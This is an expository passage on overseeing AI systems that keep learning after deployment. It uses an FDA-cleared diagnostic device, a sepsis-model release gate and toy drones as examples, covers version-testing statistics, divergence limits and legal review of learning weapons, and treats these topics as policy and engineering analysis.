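In the test, both versions diagnosed the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Specialists had already established each patient's diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients.

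To be accepted, version 2 had to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clearing more than 80% of those without it (specificity). It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
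| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Version 2 passed easily, since even the lower ends of the intervals are well above −10. The intervals include zero, so the test does not establish that version 2 is better. The limit was also fairly loose, since a version 5 points worse at detecting the disease would have passed with the same uncertainty.

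Such losses could add up if each version were tested only against the one before it. Three updates that each lost 5 points would leave the device 15 points worse than the version the FDA first authorised. The FDA therefore recommends testing every new version against both the last version and the original.

The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. Based on the published totals, version 2 was correct for eight of the other ten and version 1 for two. Version 2 was therefore correct for 220 of the 222 patients that version 1 had got right, a backward compatibility of 99.1%. A doctor used to version 1 would have seen only two new mistakes in 300 cases.

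Testing every version on the same set of patients makes versions easy to compare, but that set gradually stops resembling the patients doctors see. Changing the patients along with the device makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose the old version scored 90% on last year's patients but only 80% on this year's, and the new version scores 86% on this year's. The device seems to have become 4 points worse, although the new version is 6 points better than the old one on current patients. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA (2026) propose separately measuring the effect of changing the device and the effect of changing the patients, along with how much earlier knowledge each version keeps. In their simulations, gradual changes in the patient population allowed stable learning, but rapid changes created a trade-off between learning new material and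 keeping the old.

Fibresolve keeps version 1 as a fallback for patients whose breathing measurement is missing, which applied to 29 of the 300. A plan also needs rules for a rollback, in which the maker restores the old version for everyone because the new one performs badly in practice. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for a rollback, but does not set any itself.

The old version may not be safe either. Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated this with software that decides whether to release each retrained version of a sepsis model. The software compared every candidate with the first version, which had caught 72.3% of cases. One candidate caught 70.2%, which was above the 65% minimum but exceeded the permitted drop of 1.5 points, so the software sent the decision to a person. Later, the researchers deliberately fed in corrupted data. The next candidate caught only 42.8% of cases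 and the software rejected it, but the version in use also failed on the corrupted data.

At that point there was no good version to install. The researchers deliberately caused the failures and chose the limits for illustration, so the test checked the software's decisions but did not measure how often such events occur. The test suggests that a plan for a drone fleet should include a third option, such as grounding the drones or switching to manual control.

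A record should show what software each unit runs. Fibresolve runs in the cloud, so its maker does not have to update a machine in each hospital. But the path through the software depends on the patient, so a useful record would attach both the version and the path to each result. For drones, the record should list the policy on each one, when it was installed, which test it passed and which version it replaced.

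A version number is not enough to identify the weights of a drone that changes them itself. The drone could also report a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from all the weights. Two drones with the same hash almost certainly have the same weights. If their hashes differ, the owner knows that their weights differ, but not how many of their manoeuvres this affects.

### Whether a plan keeps units alike

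The limits in Fibresolve's plan concern how well a version performs, and such limits do not ensure that separately changed units behave alike. Suppose two hospitals retrained the software locally and each new version was right for 76% of patients, as version 2 was. Both could pass, but if they made entirely different mistakes, they would disagree on 48% of patients. In practice they would probably share many mistakes, but the plan would not guarantee it.

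To limit divergence, a plan has to limit how far each version may move from a common reference. If *D* is again the share of cases on which two versions disagree, *o* is the original, and *f* and *g* are two local versions, then

*D*(*f*, *g*) ≤ *D*(*f*, *o*) + *D*(*g*, *o*)

This holds because wherever *f* and *g* differ, at least one of them must also differ from *o*. If every local version has to match the original in at least 95% of cases, any two of them can disagree in at most 10%. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on 3.3% of patients, so two local versions that each stayed that close to version 1 could disagree on at most 6.7%.

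The toy drones show why the reference must stay fixed. Suppose a plan lets each drone adjust its factory weight of 0.6 to anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65. At 0.55 a drone climbs when it has more than about 18 metres of clear air, and at 0.65 when it has more than about 15. However long the drones learn, they can disagree only between those two distances, and a pilot can learn that range. If the plan instead let each update move the weight by up to 0.05 from the previous version, one drone could reach 0.75 after three updates and another 0.45. They would then disagree between about 13 and 22 metres.

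The fixed limit also restricts useful learning. Lowering its weight to 0.4 helped Drone B avoid branches in the forest. This plan would stop the weight at 0.55, so the drone would hit more of them. The owner could allow a wider range, add an input for trees so that one policy suits both places, or accept that forest drones need pilots trained for them.

Engineers cannot translate a limit on a real network's weights into a simple range of situations, so they have to compare the actions of the original and changed versions on test cases. A changed version could match the original in 95% of cases and still differ in every emergency, so a plan might require complete agreement in certain critical situations and allow more freedom elsewhere.

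The FDA's guidance already contains much of what such a limit would need. In it, the FDA uses the original device as a fixed reference and asks makers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on a new version and report meaningful differences. A maker could use the same results to count changed answers, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did. But the guidance is mainly about whether each version is safe and effective. Global changes give every device the same version, but local changes can make devices diverge even if each one meets its own limits.

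### Legal review of weapons that learn in the field

For weapons, the limits also have to reflect the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Only a few states are known to carry out these legal reviews, including the United States, which has not joined the protocol.

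A reviewer can test how a frozen weapon behaves. For a weapon that learns in the field, the reviewer would have to foresee what it might encounter, how each experience would change it, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. This is probably impossible except for tightly restricted systems.

Many legal scholars therefore favour repeating the review after deployment. This fits the common view that a weapon counts as new again after a legally important modification. It should not matter whether a technician or the weapon's own software made the change. However, Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and a weapon that learns an unlawful behaviour in March may act on it for three months if the next review is in June.

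To avoid this, each review would have to cover what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The state would then need to schedule reviews according to how fast the weapon learns, and would probably have to restrict what it can learn.

Some learning may not require another review. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is pursuing the same goal more efficiently. If it also learns to fire when civilians are closer than the original review assumed, the legal risk changes, even if the weapon now hits its target more often. A reviewer could allow the first kind of learning and forbid the second. Likewise, a system might be allowed to get better at recognising civilians but not to loosen the rules that protect them.

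If every weapon learns from its own experience, approving one does not show that the others are lawful. Reviewing 1,000 munitions separately each month would take 12,000 reviews a year, some in combat zones that specialists may be unable to enter. Researchers are working on systems that report their own changes, so that lawyers would need to examine only the units that had changed significantly. This approach depends on the software correctly identifying which changes matter legally.

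A fixed limit could reduce the work further. If all the munitions start with the same policy, and separate software keeps each one within the same approved range of behaviour, one review of that range could cover them all, whatever each has learned. The range would have to be defined in terms that matter in law, such as a minimum distance from civilians. The software would also have to measure whatever the range specifies correctly, and a munition that mistakes a civilian for a soldier would get that distance wrong.
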